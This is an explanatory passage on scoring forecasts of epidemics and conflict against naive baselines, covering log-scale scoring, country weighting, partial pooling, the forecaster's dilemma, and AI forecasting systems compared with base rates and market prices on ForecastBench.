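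No single model was responsible for the ensemble's success everywhere. Two weeks ahead, the ensemble beat every individual model in 12 of the 32 countries for cases and in 26 for deaths. In the other 20 countries, at least one model predicted cases better, but a forecaster would have had to know in advance which one. The evaluation excluded forecasts made around data points that were later revised by more than 5%, so it provides little evidence about accuracy when reported data are unreliable.

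The same evaluation shows that an average of ratios can be fragile. The organisers first combined the teams' forecasts with the mean and later switched to the median. When they recalculated both versions for the whole year, the average ratio for deaths one week ahead was 1.81 for the mean-based ensemble and 0.61 for the median-based one. Both used the same forecasts, but a few wildly wrong submissions can distort a mean.

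### Weighting the countries

Even the skill from total errors is an average of country results, with each country's ratio weighted by its share of persistence's total error. In the opening example, the violent country accounts for 200 of the 240 deaths in that total, so it gets 83% of the weight. An evaluator can choose other weights, and the table shows the results of applying them to the same ten errors.

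| Weight each country by | Weight of the violent country | Average error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence's error | 83% | 1.00 |
| An agency's budget, three-quarters of it in the violent country | 75% | 0.95 |
| Population, if 40% of the people live in the violent country | 40% | 0.74 |
| Nothing (all equal) | 20% | 0.62 |

Weighting countries by their number of events gives the most weight to places where most people are dying. But one war may then decide the result, and the weights can distort the forecasts if they depend on what happens during the test. Suppose a country has a 10% risk of war, and an error there counts ten times as much if war breaks out. Under a proper score with these weights, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a risk of about 53%, because war has a weighted probability of 1.0 (0.1 × 10) against 0.9 for peace, and 1.0/1.9 is about 53%. Weights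 based on deaths in earlier years do not create this incentive.

Population weights are stable and easy to obtain. They suit questions such as how well a system serves the average person, but in a worldwide test they would give China and India about a third of the total weight, regardless of what happened in Sudan or Ukraine.

Weights based on decisions come closest to measuring a forecast's value. An aid agency could weight each country by the money it would move in response to a warning. Other agencies would need different weights, and an agency may not know its own in advance. Anyone who sets the weights after seeing the results can get almost any figure between 0.62 and 1.00 in this example.

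Dividing each country's error by its baseline's error removes the difference in scale, so the violent country no longer dominates. But very quiet countries, where the baseline's error is close to zero, can dominate instead. An evaluator can limit this by taking the baseline's error from earlier years and setting a minimum for it, such as one death a month, before the test begins.

### Scoring the logarithm of the count

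Evaluators can also reduce the influence of large countries by taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend doing this alongside the usual scores. If weekly cases double from 1,000 to 2,000, forecasts of 1,000 and 4,000 have absolute errors of 1,000 and 2,000, but on the natural log scale both are off by 0.69 because each is wrong by a factor of two.

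In an epidemic that grows exponentially, a forecast's error on the log scale equals the error in its average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. The absolute error is larger when a forecast overestimates the growth rate than when it underestimates it by the same amount. This helps persistence in an upswing, because persistence assumes no growth and so underestimates the rate.

In the opening example, suppose 1,000 people die in the violent country, where persistence predicted 1,200 and the model 1,220. In each calm country, 20 people die, while persistence predicted 30 and the model 25. If the evaluator adds 1 to every count and takes logarithms, the model's skill rises from zero to 39%.

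Teams that submit percentiles don't need to change their forecasts for the log scale. The logarithm preserves the order of the counts, so the median of the logarithms is the logarithm of the median, and the same holds for every other percentile. The percentiles a team believes are therefore its best submission on both scales. Squared error lacks this property, so the log scale in the first VIEWS competition changed the number that teams should have reported.

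Taking the logarithm of the finished scores, rather than of the counts before scoring, rewards overconfidence. Bosse and colleagues simulated a case in which the true distribution had a spread of 1 on the log scale, but a forecaster got the best expected result by claiming a spread of 0.9. They also warn against dividing forecasts and outcomes by the count that later occurs. Dividing by population or by an earlier count is safe, because both are known when the forecaster makes the prediction.

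#### What changed in the European rankings

Bosse and colleagues rescored seven sets of European Hub forecasts, including the ensemble and the baseline, for March 2021 to December 2022. On the original scale, the typical score two weeks ahead grew almost in proportion to the number of cases predicted. By their fitted curve, a forecast of 100,000 cases had a typical score more than 3,000 times that of a forecast of 10. On the log scale, the typical score of the smaller forecast was about twice that of the larger one.

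The ensemble came first on both scales. For cases, the two largest changes were that a model called ILM-EKF improved and the Hub's baseline got worse. ILM-EKF had often predicted too many cases, which the log scale penalises less. The log scale also penalised every forecast more for missing the start of a wave and less for missing the downturn after a peak. The order of the forecasts mostly stayed the same for any single week and country. The rankings changed because the averages gave more weight to different weeks and countries.

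The baseline's decline matters for any claim to have beaten persistence. Its ranges often reached zero, and the log scale stretches the distance between zero and other small numbers. For a forecast of 50 cases with a range from 0 to 100, adding 1 and taking logs puts the upper end 0.68 from the middle and the lower end 3.93 from it. A model could therefore improve a good deal relative to this baseline just by excluding zero from its ranges. The baseline would be a fairer test if the evaluator built its spread from past changes in the logarithm, so that a count of 50 was as likely to double as to halve.

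For conflict deaths, zeros cause more trouble because they are so common. The evaluator must add some number a to each count before taking logarithms, and the choice of a determines how much weight small countries get. The table compares two misses, a forecast of zero when one person dies and a forecast of 1,000 when 2,000 die.

| Scale | Error for the missed single death | Error for the 1,000 missed deaths | Second error relative to first |
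|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, a = 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Logarithm, a = 10 | 0.095 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Logarithm, a = 100 | 0.010 | 0.65 | 65 |
| No logarithm | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Few people would accept the first row as a measure of how well a system forecasts war. Bosse and colleagues found the same pattern in the European data. With a = 0.001, the smallest countries had the most influence, and with a set to ten times the median count, the weights were close to those of the original scale. They suggest plotting each country's average score for several values of a and choosing a value that matches the user's priorities. Organisers would need to announce that value in advance, as they would any other error measure.

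They also mention an argument for leaving the counts untransformed, that errors should carry the most weight where the most people are ill. Reporting both scales is a sensible compromise, because if a model beats persistence on only one, readers can tell whether its advantage lies in large outbreaks or small ones.

### How accurate is CAST by country?

ACLED publishes accuracy figures for its CAST system, but they are hard to compare with persistence. When CAST still forecast by calendar month, its reports gave the error in the worldwide number of violent events. They also gave the number of countries where the forecast was within 5% of the outcome, counting only countries with at least 20 events. The table shows these figures for December 2024 (ACLED, 2025), April 2025 (ACLED, 2025) and May 2025 (ACLED, 2025).

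| Month | Events forecast | Events recorded | Difference | Countries within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 16,227 | 13,550 | −16% | 8 |
| April 2025 | 14,267 | 14,809 | +4% | 6 |
| May 2025 | 14,583 | 15,767 | +8% | 5 |

CAST did best on individual countries in the month it did worst on the world total. In April the total was only 4% off, partly because CAST predicted too few events in Yemen, Palestine and Ukraine and too many in Sudan and Syria, and these errors offset each other. This offsetting doesn't help an aid worker in Sudan, who needs an accurate forecast for Sudan.

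The reports don't give the number of countries with at least 20 events, so the share within 5% is unknown. They also don't include a naive baseline. The CAST dashboard shows each forecast next to the country's moving average over a period the user chooses, but only as context.

The reports allow a comparison with persistence for one month. ACLED published April's count of 14,809 events with its forecast for May. Repeating that count would have missed the May total by 958 events, whereas CAST missed it by 1,184. One worldwide total proves very little, and CAST may have beaten persistence in most countries. Anyone with access to ACLED's *CAST monthly results*, a restricted file of past forecasts and outcomes, could count the wins and losses by country, but a fair test would also need the counts as they stood when CAST made each forecast.

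Some of CAST's errors may be systematic. It predicted too few events in Ukraine in both April and May 2025, and ACLED (2024) reported the same for September 2024. But if each miss were equally likely to be too high or too low, all three would fall in the same direction a quarter of the time. CAST's forecasts for Palestine were too high in September 2024 and too low in April and May 2025.

### Separating real differences from noise

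Testing each country separately produces false wins. Suppose a model is exactly as accurate as persistence in 50 countries, and an evaluator runs a one-sided test at the 5% level in each. On average, the model will significantly beat persistence in two or three countries, and the chance of at least one such win is 92%. A press release could then present the model as a success in those countries.

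The number of countries where a forecast wins is more informative than the list of those countries. If the countries were independent, six or more significant wins out of 50 would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so at least some of them would probably be real. But if ten countries passed the test, about a quarter of those wins could still be false, and we could not tell which ones from the test.

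But countries' results are seldom independent. Krymova and colleagues' model had a lower mean absolute error than persistence in 72 of 80 countries, when chance would give about 40. If the results of any two countries had a correlation of 0.1, the 80 countries would carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and a 90% share of wins would be 2.4 standard deviations above half. This is still fairly good evidence that the model was better overall, but it is much weaker evidence about the eight countries where the model lost, since Krymova and colleagues did not report a significance test for each country.

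#### Partial pooling

An evaluator who wants an estimate for each country can use partial pooling, which moves each country's result towards the worldwide average, and moves it further when the country has less data. This is a compromise between using only the country's own result, which treats noise as real differences, and using only the average, which ignores the differences that are real. Damped persistence similarly pulls the last count towards the mean because part of that count is chance.

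Let x be the skill measured in a country, s its standard error, m the average skill across countries, and t the standard deviation of the true skills. If the errors and the true skills both follow normal distributions, the best estimate is

m + [t²/(t² + s²)] × (x − m).

Suppose the average skill is 10%, the true skills have a standard deviation of 10 points, and two countries both show a skill of 40%.

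| | Standard error | Share of the difference kept | Estimated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with few violent months | 20 points | 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2 | 16% |
| Country with many | 5 points | 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8 | 34% |

The evaluator has to estimate t from the results. If measured skills vary between countries with a standard deviation of 22 points and the typical standard error is 20, the true variance is roughly 22² − 20² = 84, which makes t about 9 points. Most of the apparent variation between countries would then be noise. Pooling the logarithm of each error ratio is better than pooling the skill itself, because skill has no lower limit.

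Forecasters use the same idea to build models. Kriston (2020), in *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth*, fitted a single hierarchical model to 251 countries and regions at the end of March 2020, when many of them had only a few weeks of data. A hierarchical model estimates a separate curve for each place but assumes the curves resemble one another. Kriston found that the forecasts were very accurate in nearly all regions two weeks ahead, and less accurate at one and two months.

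Partial pooling depends on the assumption that nothing known beforehand distinguishes one country from another, which is implausible for countries as different as Ukraine and Iceland. If a model works unusually well in one war, pooling will understate its skill there. A standard error based on a single war is also unreliable, so the formula may pull that country's result too far toward the average or not far enough. In a country without deaths, the error ratio may be undefined, and the estimate is then just the average of the other countries.

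#### Groups fixed in advance

Pooling within groups of similar countries makes the assumption more plausible. An evaluator could group countries by region, by the number of deaths in the previous five years or by how quickly events reach the database. Grouping also reduces the number of tests, so a strict correction leaves a threshold of 1% per test for five groups, compared with 0.1% for 50 countries.

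The evaluator must define the groups before seeing the results. Krymova and colleagues' observation about plateaus, for example, is a good hypothesis, but it can't be tested on the same data it came from. They could define a plateau, list the countries that meet the definition, and check whether persistence wins there the following year.

Mittermaier and colleagues defined the regions for their conflict models using only data from before the first test year. They used an algorithm to group cells with past violence into eleven clusters, then merged these into six so that each had at least 1,000 cell-months with deaths. Even in regions this large, the result may come from one war, and the model can fail in a country despite a good regional average.

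### Choosing a different model for each country

If different models win in different countries, using the winner in each seems natural. Krymova and colleagues compared their model with six others, including the ensemble, in 31 European countries. Their model had the best weighted interval score in only eight countries, but was in the top three in 25. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* likewise reports that the model with the most accurate twelve-week forecasts worldwide was not the most accurate in every region.

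Choosing the better forecast for each country after seeing the results creates an apparent gain even when the forecasts are equally good. Suppose two forecasts are equally accurate everywhere, but chance gives the measured difference in each country a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing the better one in each country will appear to improve on using one throughout by about 8 points on average, but the average improvement the next year will be zero. With seven models to choose from, the false gain would be larger.

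The choice therefore needs its own test on later data. An evaluator can choose a model for each country using the first three years, score those fixed choices on the fourth, then move both periods forward a year and repeat. The country-specific choices should beat both persistence and the single model that performed best overall in the same earlier years.

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, ran a test of this kind on European Hub forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France. Each week for a year, they ranked the models in each country by their scores over the previous four weeks, counting only forecasts whose outcomes were already known. They combined the best three, five, eight or ten and compared each combination with the median of all available models.

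Selecting the models that had recently performed best made little difference on average across the five countries. Each way of combining the selected models tended to help in some countries and hurt in others, a difference Becker and colleagues attribute mainly to chance. For deaths, selection more often made the forecasts worse. Four weeks of past performance may be too little to identify a good model, but a longer window would adapt more slowly when the epidemic changed. Including more models generally improved the ensemble, with most of the gain reached by the fourth model.

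The result is similar for conflict forecasts over several years. For each of six regions, Mittermaier and colleagues used either models trained on the whole area or models trained only on that region, whichever had done best over the previous three years. These forecasts had an average CRPS of 0.437 over the six test years, compared with 0.436 for using the whole-area model everywhere. Choosing by the previous one or two years gave worse forecasts, and using five years brought no real improvement. Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that performance varies too much from year to year for past success to be a good guide.

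Neither study rules out that choosing a model by country could improve forecasts. Becker and colleagues covered only five countries, and Mittermaier and colleagues gave both sets of models the same data. A regional model might do better with local sources that do not exist elsewhere, such as records kept by a West African organisation. But a forecaster who wants a separate model for each country should have to show that it helps, since so far a single model or a broad ensemble has done about as well.

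The same caution applies to choosing a different baseline for each country. Comparing a model with whichever naive rule did best in each country during the test is too strict, and comparing it with whichever did worst is far too lenient. An evaluator could use persistence where r was above 0.5 in earlier years and the long-run average elsewhere, but damped persistence makes the same adjustment gradually and needs no cut-off. If the baseline differs between countries, the evaluator should also report every country's skill against one common baseline, because a country's forecast may otherwise look better only because its baseline was easier to beat.

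## Forecasting change: outbreaks, escalations and yes-or-no questions

Persistence can never predict a new war, however an evaluator weights the countries. A model may therefore have a higher average error than persistence and still be the only one of the two that is useful for warning of new wars. The scoring committee of the 2020–21 VIEWS competition similarly wrote that policymakers need forecasts of change even more than forecasts of whether conflict will occur.

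A hypothetical example shows how little an average error can reveal. Suppose that conflict breaks out in 10 of 1,000 peaceful country-months. A model gives 50 of them a 10% risk and the other 950 a 0.5% risk. Five of the ten outbreaks occur among those 50, whereas a random 50 would contain half an outbreak on average.

The usual error measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (lower is better).

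| Forecast | Total Brier score | Total absolute error | Outbreaks among the 50 cases with the highest forecast risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence (0% everywhere) | 10.0 | 10.0 | Cannot rank the cases |
| Model | 9.5 | 18.7 | 5 of 10 |

The model finds half of the outbreaks in 5% of the cases. But its Brier score is only 5% better than persistence's, and its absolute error is almost twice as large.

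The objection therefore holds for absolute error, but it is weaker for the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. If a model's probabilities match how often outbreaks occur, its expected Brier score cannot be worse than the score from forecasting 0% everywhere. A model that does worse than this baseline over a long test must have greatly overstated the risk. It may still rank countries well, but the modeller should correct the probabilities before anyone acts on them.

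### The hard problem

Conflict is hard to predict in a previously peaceful country because the baseline risk is very low, as Mueller and Rauh explain in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*. In the example above, the warning sign appeared before half of the outbreaks and in only 4.5% of the quiet months, yet 45 of the 50 alarms were false. In a country where the risk was already 30%, perhaps because a war had just ended, a sign this informative would raise the risk to more than 80%, so most alarms would be correct.

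To find such signals, Mueller and Rauh used a topic model to sort their newspaper articles into themes without using any information about conflict. They then trained a random forest to identify which themes tended to come before violence. They used the resulting risk estimates in a simple model of a decision-maker who chooses how many interventions to make to minimise the total cost of conflict and intervention.

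A decision-maker with a limited budget needs to know which peaceful countries are most at risk, so as to intervene there first. Persistence cannot rank these countries, so a decision-maker relying on it could only intervene in all of them or none. The savings that Mueller and Rauh see in prevention depend both on reliable forecasts and on how often interventions work, which no test of forecasts can measure.

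### Scoring only the months when something changed

Scoring only the months with outbreaks gives the best score to a forecaster who always predicts one, so it is a poor remedy even if quiet months make a model's value hard to see.

Suppose two people forecast the risk of an outbreak in one country for ten months. Troops gather at the border before months 3, 4, 8 and 9, and outbreaks follow in months 4 and 9. The careful forecaster gives a 50% risk for the four months that follow a troop buildup and 5% for the other six. The alarmist forecasts 100% every month. The table gives average Brier scores for both forecasters and for a forecast of 0% every month.

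| Months scored | Careful forecaster | Alarmist | Always 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The two with outbreaks | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The four with troop movements | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The alarmist has a perfect score in the months with outbreaks, although the forecasts contain no information. Scoring only the months when violence started or stopped would not help, because a forecaster who always predicted the opposite of the previous month would be right every time.

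In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem and observed that the public often judges forecasts only after a catastrophe. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, and sentenced each to six years in prison. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. Judged on that earthquake alone, someone who had predicted one in L'Aquila every week for twenty years would have looked like a better forecaster than the scientists, because the false alarms would not have counted.

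To measure the effect, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes. Each was the sum of a part that a good forecaster could know, with variance 1/3, and random noise with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knew the first part and the variance of the noise. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution, as in climatology. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast.

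| Forecaster | Absolute error, all outcomes | Absolute error, largest 5% | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist does by far the worst over all outcomes but the best over the largest 5%. Extreme outcomes are usually due partly to large noise, which nobody could have predicted. The largest 5% of outcomes averaged about 2.1, and the perfect forecaster could foresee only a third of that, or 0.7. Its forecasts were therefore about 1.4 too low on average, while the extremist's were about 1.1 too high.

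The problem fades when outcomes are highly predictable. When the same simulations had little noise, the perfect forecaster won even on the extreme outcomes. Outbreaks of war in peaceful countries are hard to predict, so selecting by outcome is most misleading for events like these.

Reporting the quiet months separately doesn't remove the bias. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday, and its managers ask whether the sales forecast was too low. Even a well-calibrated forecast will look too low on the days with the highest sales. Similarly, the careful forecaster's 50% looks too low in months 4 and 9 and too high in months 3 and 8, though it was right on average across the four months.

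### Fairer tests of a warning

An evaluator can safely select months by what was known before the forecast. The last row of the ten-month table keeps only the four months with troop movements, and the careful forecaster wins again. For conflict, the evaluator might keep countries that had an upcoming election, a war in a neighboring country or a coup in the past year. These filters all remove most of the easy zeros without using the outcome.

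Lerch and colleagues show that selecting cases by the forecast itself is also sound. An evaluator can take every month to which a model gave an outbreak risk of about 10% and check whether outbreaks occurred in about 10% of them. This works better for checking one model than for comparing two, because forecasters who know that only risks above 10% count can avoid being scored on a difficult month by forecasting 9%.

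#### Threshold-weighted scores

For whole distributions of deaths, an evaluator can keep every month but count only errors about large death tolls. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds a weight w(x) to the ordinary formula:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx.

A simple choice is a weight of 1 above some number of deaths and 0 below it. The weight depends on x, the death toll at which the score evaluates the forecast, and not on y, the number of people who died. The score therefore remains proper and still penalizes false alarms.

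Take the country with a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 100, and set the threshold at 50 deaths.

| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 100 die | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.5 | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| Always 0 deaths | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Always 100 deaths | 50 | 0 | 45 |

An evaluator who looked only at months with 100 deaths would rank the last forecast first, but it is far behind over all months. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a threshold at the 95th percentile also restored the correct order of the forecasters, with scores of 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist.

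Threshold weighting doesn't make a forecast of zero easier to beat, though. In the table, the true distribution beats it by 10%, the same as on the ordinary CRPS, and this lead shrinks in the same way when the risk is lower. Weighting mainly stops errors about small death tolls from deciding the result. It may not make a better forecast easier to detect, either. In the first simulations that Lerch and colleagues ran with the Diebold-Mariano test, weighted scores generally did no better than ordinary ones at showing which of two forecasts was right. For extreme thresholds, the ordinary log score did much better.

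#### Hits and false alarms at a stated cost

If the forecast is meant to trigger action, the evaluator can measure its value directly. Let C be the cost of one intervention and B the damage it prevents if an outbreak is coming. Intervening is worthwhile when the risk of an outbreak exceeds C/B. The table applies this rule to the 1,000 country-months and gives the net benefit in units of C.

| Damage prevented per outbreak | Never act (persistence) | Act on the model's 50 alarms | Act everywhere |
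|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × C | 0 | −25 | −950 |
| 20 × C | 0 | +50 | −800 |
| 500 × C | 0 | +2,450 | +4,000 |

When prevention saves little relative to its cost, persistence is the best guide, because the 45 false alarms cost more than the five correct ones save. When prevention saves 20 times its cost, the model is worth using. At 500 times, an agency that could afford it should intervene everywhere, as the alarmist advises. This differs from the forecaster's dilemma because the calculation includes the cost of every unnecessary intervention.

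The same model can therefore be useful to a foreign ministry that would send a diplomat but not to one that would have to send troops. Neither ministry can judge a model from the claim that it "predicted half of all outbreaks", because that leaves out the false alarms. Few agencies know B well, but an evaluator can report the net benefit for several values of B and let readers choose. The evaluator should also fix the alarm level before the test.

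### How the VIEWS entries did when violence changed

For October 2020, the organisers of the 2020–21 VIEWS competition reported squared errors and correlations separately for places where deaths rose, fell or stayed about the same. Almost all the entries had smaller errors than the VIEWS random forest for both rises and falls, and they were generally better at predicting rises.

Some of the best results are consistent with the forecaster's dilemma. Radford's grid-cell model tended to predict a fall wherever people had just died, and did particularly well in cells where deaths fell. Hultman, Leis and Nilsson's model had a slight tendency to predict changes that were too high, and was among the best where deaths rose. Both models may have contained real information about where violence would change, but a bias in the right direction would also have improved these scores.

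The evidence is better for two of the country models, by Mueller and Rauh and by Ettensperger, which had the best combination of error and correlation in all three groups. A model that just tended to predict rises would have done worse where deaths fell or stayed the same. But the test covered only one month in Africa, and most of the country models missed its clearest outbreak, when Islamic State violence spread from Mozambique into Tanzania.

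### Counts turned into questions

Forecasters can also turn a count into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a country will have more protests next month than usual. This makes conflict forecasts comparable with forecasts of elections or share prices. But it discards the size of the change, since one extra protest and a thousand extra protests both count as "yes".

ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests AI systems and people on future events, publishes 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms and half are generated from datasets, including ACLED's. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) describes 40 of the ACLED questions, from October and November 2025. Twenty asked whether a country would have more events of some type in a 30-day period than its 30-day average over the previous 360 days. The other twenty asked whether the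 count would exceed ten times that average, with one first added to the average so that the threshold was never zero.

Five of the 40 resolved "yes", all of them among the first twenty. (Each question has several resolution dates, and this tally seems to use only the earliest. A question about protests in Sri Lanka resolved "yes" on its third date but belongs to a batch with no "yes" in the tally.)

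"No" is usually the right answer even to the first type of question. In a country with no events, the count and the average are both zero, so the count is not above the average. Where there are events, a few bad months pull the average up. If a country has 2 events in each of eleven months and 50 in the twelfth, the average is 6, and eleven of the twelve months are below it.

The naive baseline is therefore a base rate, the share of similar questions that resolved "yes". The table gives the Brier scores of several fixed answers to the 40 questions, along with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the average Brier score). A higher index is better, and always answering 50% scores 50.

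| Answer | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50.0 |
| Always 0% | 0.125 | 64.6 |
| Always 12.5% | 0.109 | 66.9 |
| 23% for any increase, 0% for a tenfold increase | 0.094 | 69.3 |

Nobody could have known beforehand that exactly 12.5% would resolve "yes", so the last row uses base rates that Murphy calculated from ForecastBench questions in general. These forecasts have a skill of 62% against always answering 50%, without using any information about the countries. An AI system with the same skill would have shown only that it could tell the two types of question apart.

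The equivalent of persistence here is to answer according to whether the latest 30 days were above the average. This could be hard to beat on the earliest resolution date, one week after the forecast date, because 23 of the 30 days that count have already passed. Anyone with ACLED's data could already add up most of the total, though late reports would make that sum too low. For the later dates, 30 and 90 days ahead, all 30 days are still to come.

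### AI forecasters against base rates

Murphy built an agent from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that searches the web for up to ten steps, updating a probability and a short summary of the evidence. It makes five separate attempts at each question and combines them. Murphy tested it on 400 ForecastBench questions whose outcomes were already known, and filtered the search results to keep out later information. The baseline, which used no language model, gave the market price for questions from prediction platforms and the base rate for questions from datasets.

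| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions | Brier Index, dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| Market price or base rate | 81.5 | 58.3 |
| Murphy's agent | 83.8 | 62.7 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | 59.6 |
| Grok 4.20 (October only) | 79.5 | 61.4 |
| Foresight-32B (November only) | 81.0 | 57.6 |

The agent's Brier score on dataset questions was 20% lower than the baseline's, a statistically significant difference. The difference on market questions was not significant. None of the other three systems significantly beat the baseline overall, though Grok did on dataset questions.

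However, much of the agent's gain did not come from a language model. A fifth of the dataset questions asked whether a French weather station would be warmer on a later date than on the forecast date. The baseline gave all of them a 56% probability. The agent skipped the language model here and used climatology, the share of days near the same date in past years that had been warmer. It reached a Brier Index of 60.8, or a Brier score of about 0.154. If the baseline scored about 0.25, as a forecast close to 50% usually does, these questions account for roughly half of the agent's gain on dataset questions.

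That gain is also less certain than one would expect from the number of questions. Temperatures at the stations are highly correlated, and the questions cover only two forecast dates and three horizons, so they amount to a handful of independent tests. Murphy treated each outcome as a separate observation when testing for significance.

These results give little evidence that the agent can predict conflict. It had no access to ACLED's data and relied on web searches. Murphy reports that every method did well on the ACLED questions and attributes this to their extreme base rates. Croicu and von der Maase's test of language models on conflict trends addressed the question more directly, but the baseline their models beat seems to have used older data.

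AI systems have nevertheless become very good at forecasting in general. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the leading systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. On an early ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

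A contest on the same questions gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional Metaculus forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But this result doesn't show whether the bots would beat a naive rule, because the experts themselves may have done little better than one.

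### Market prices as a reference

For questions that people bet on, the market price is much harder to beat than a base rate. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before the forecast date, so a system can do well by repeating it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the correlation comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's own earlier work.

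In the forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used ForecastBench's public data to calculate what copying would score. The table gives the results for market questions in August 2026, on a difficulty-adjusted version of the Brier Index.

| Forecast | Adjusted Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
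| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the forecast date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The test models scored 51.5 without the market price, barely beating a constant forecast of 50%, and 68.1 with it, which was worse than copying the price. Without these baselines, a reader might mistake the higher score for evidence that the models had learned to use market information well.

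Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price on the forecast date. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without it, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did. Dominus considers it fair to skip the correction for these two because other people had already singled them out. That argument is weak for Cassi, which drew attention because it had come first on largely the same questions.

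The market price also becomes harder to beat as the event approaches. If a price of p is well calibrated, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p). Suppose "yes" trades at 30% two months before a ceasefire deadline, which gives an expected score of 0.21. By the final week, the price has risen to 80% if talks have gone well, or fallen to 5% if they have gone badly. The original 30% was right only if talks had a one-in-three chance of going well. The expected score in the final week is then 0.16/3 + 2 × 0.0475/3, or about 0.085.

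Across 3,175 questions in ForecastBench's data, Dominus found that the price shown to forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.0843. The price on the forecast date, ten days later, had an average score of 0.0767, which is 9% lower.

Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests language models on prediction-market questions, also uses market prices as a reference. An evaluator who uses such a reference has to compare each forecast with the price at the time of the forecast. A forecast of 30% made two months before the deadline would look poor next to the final week's price, even if it was the best anyone could have done at the time. A model that forecasts in the final week could easily beat the two-month-old price by reading the news.
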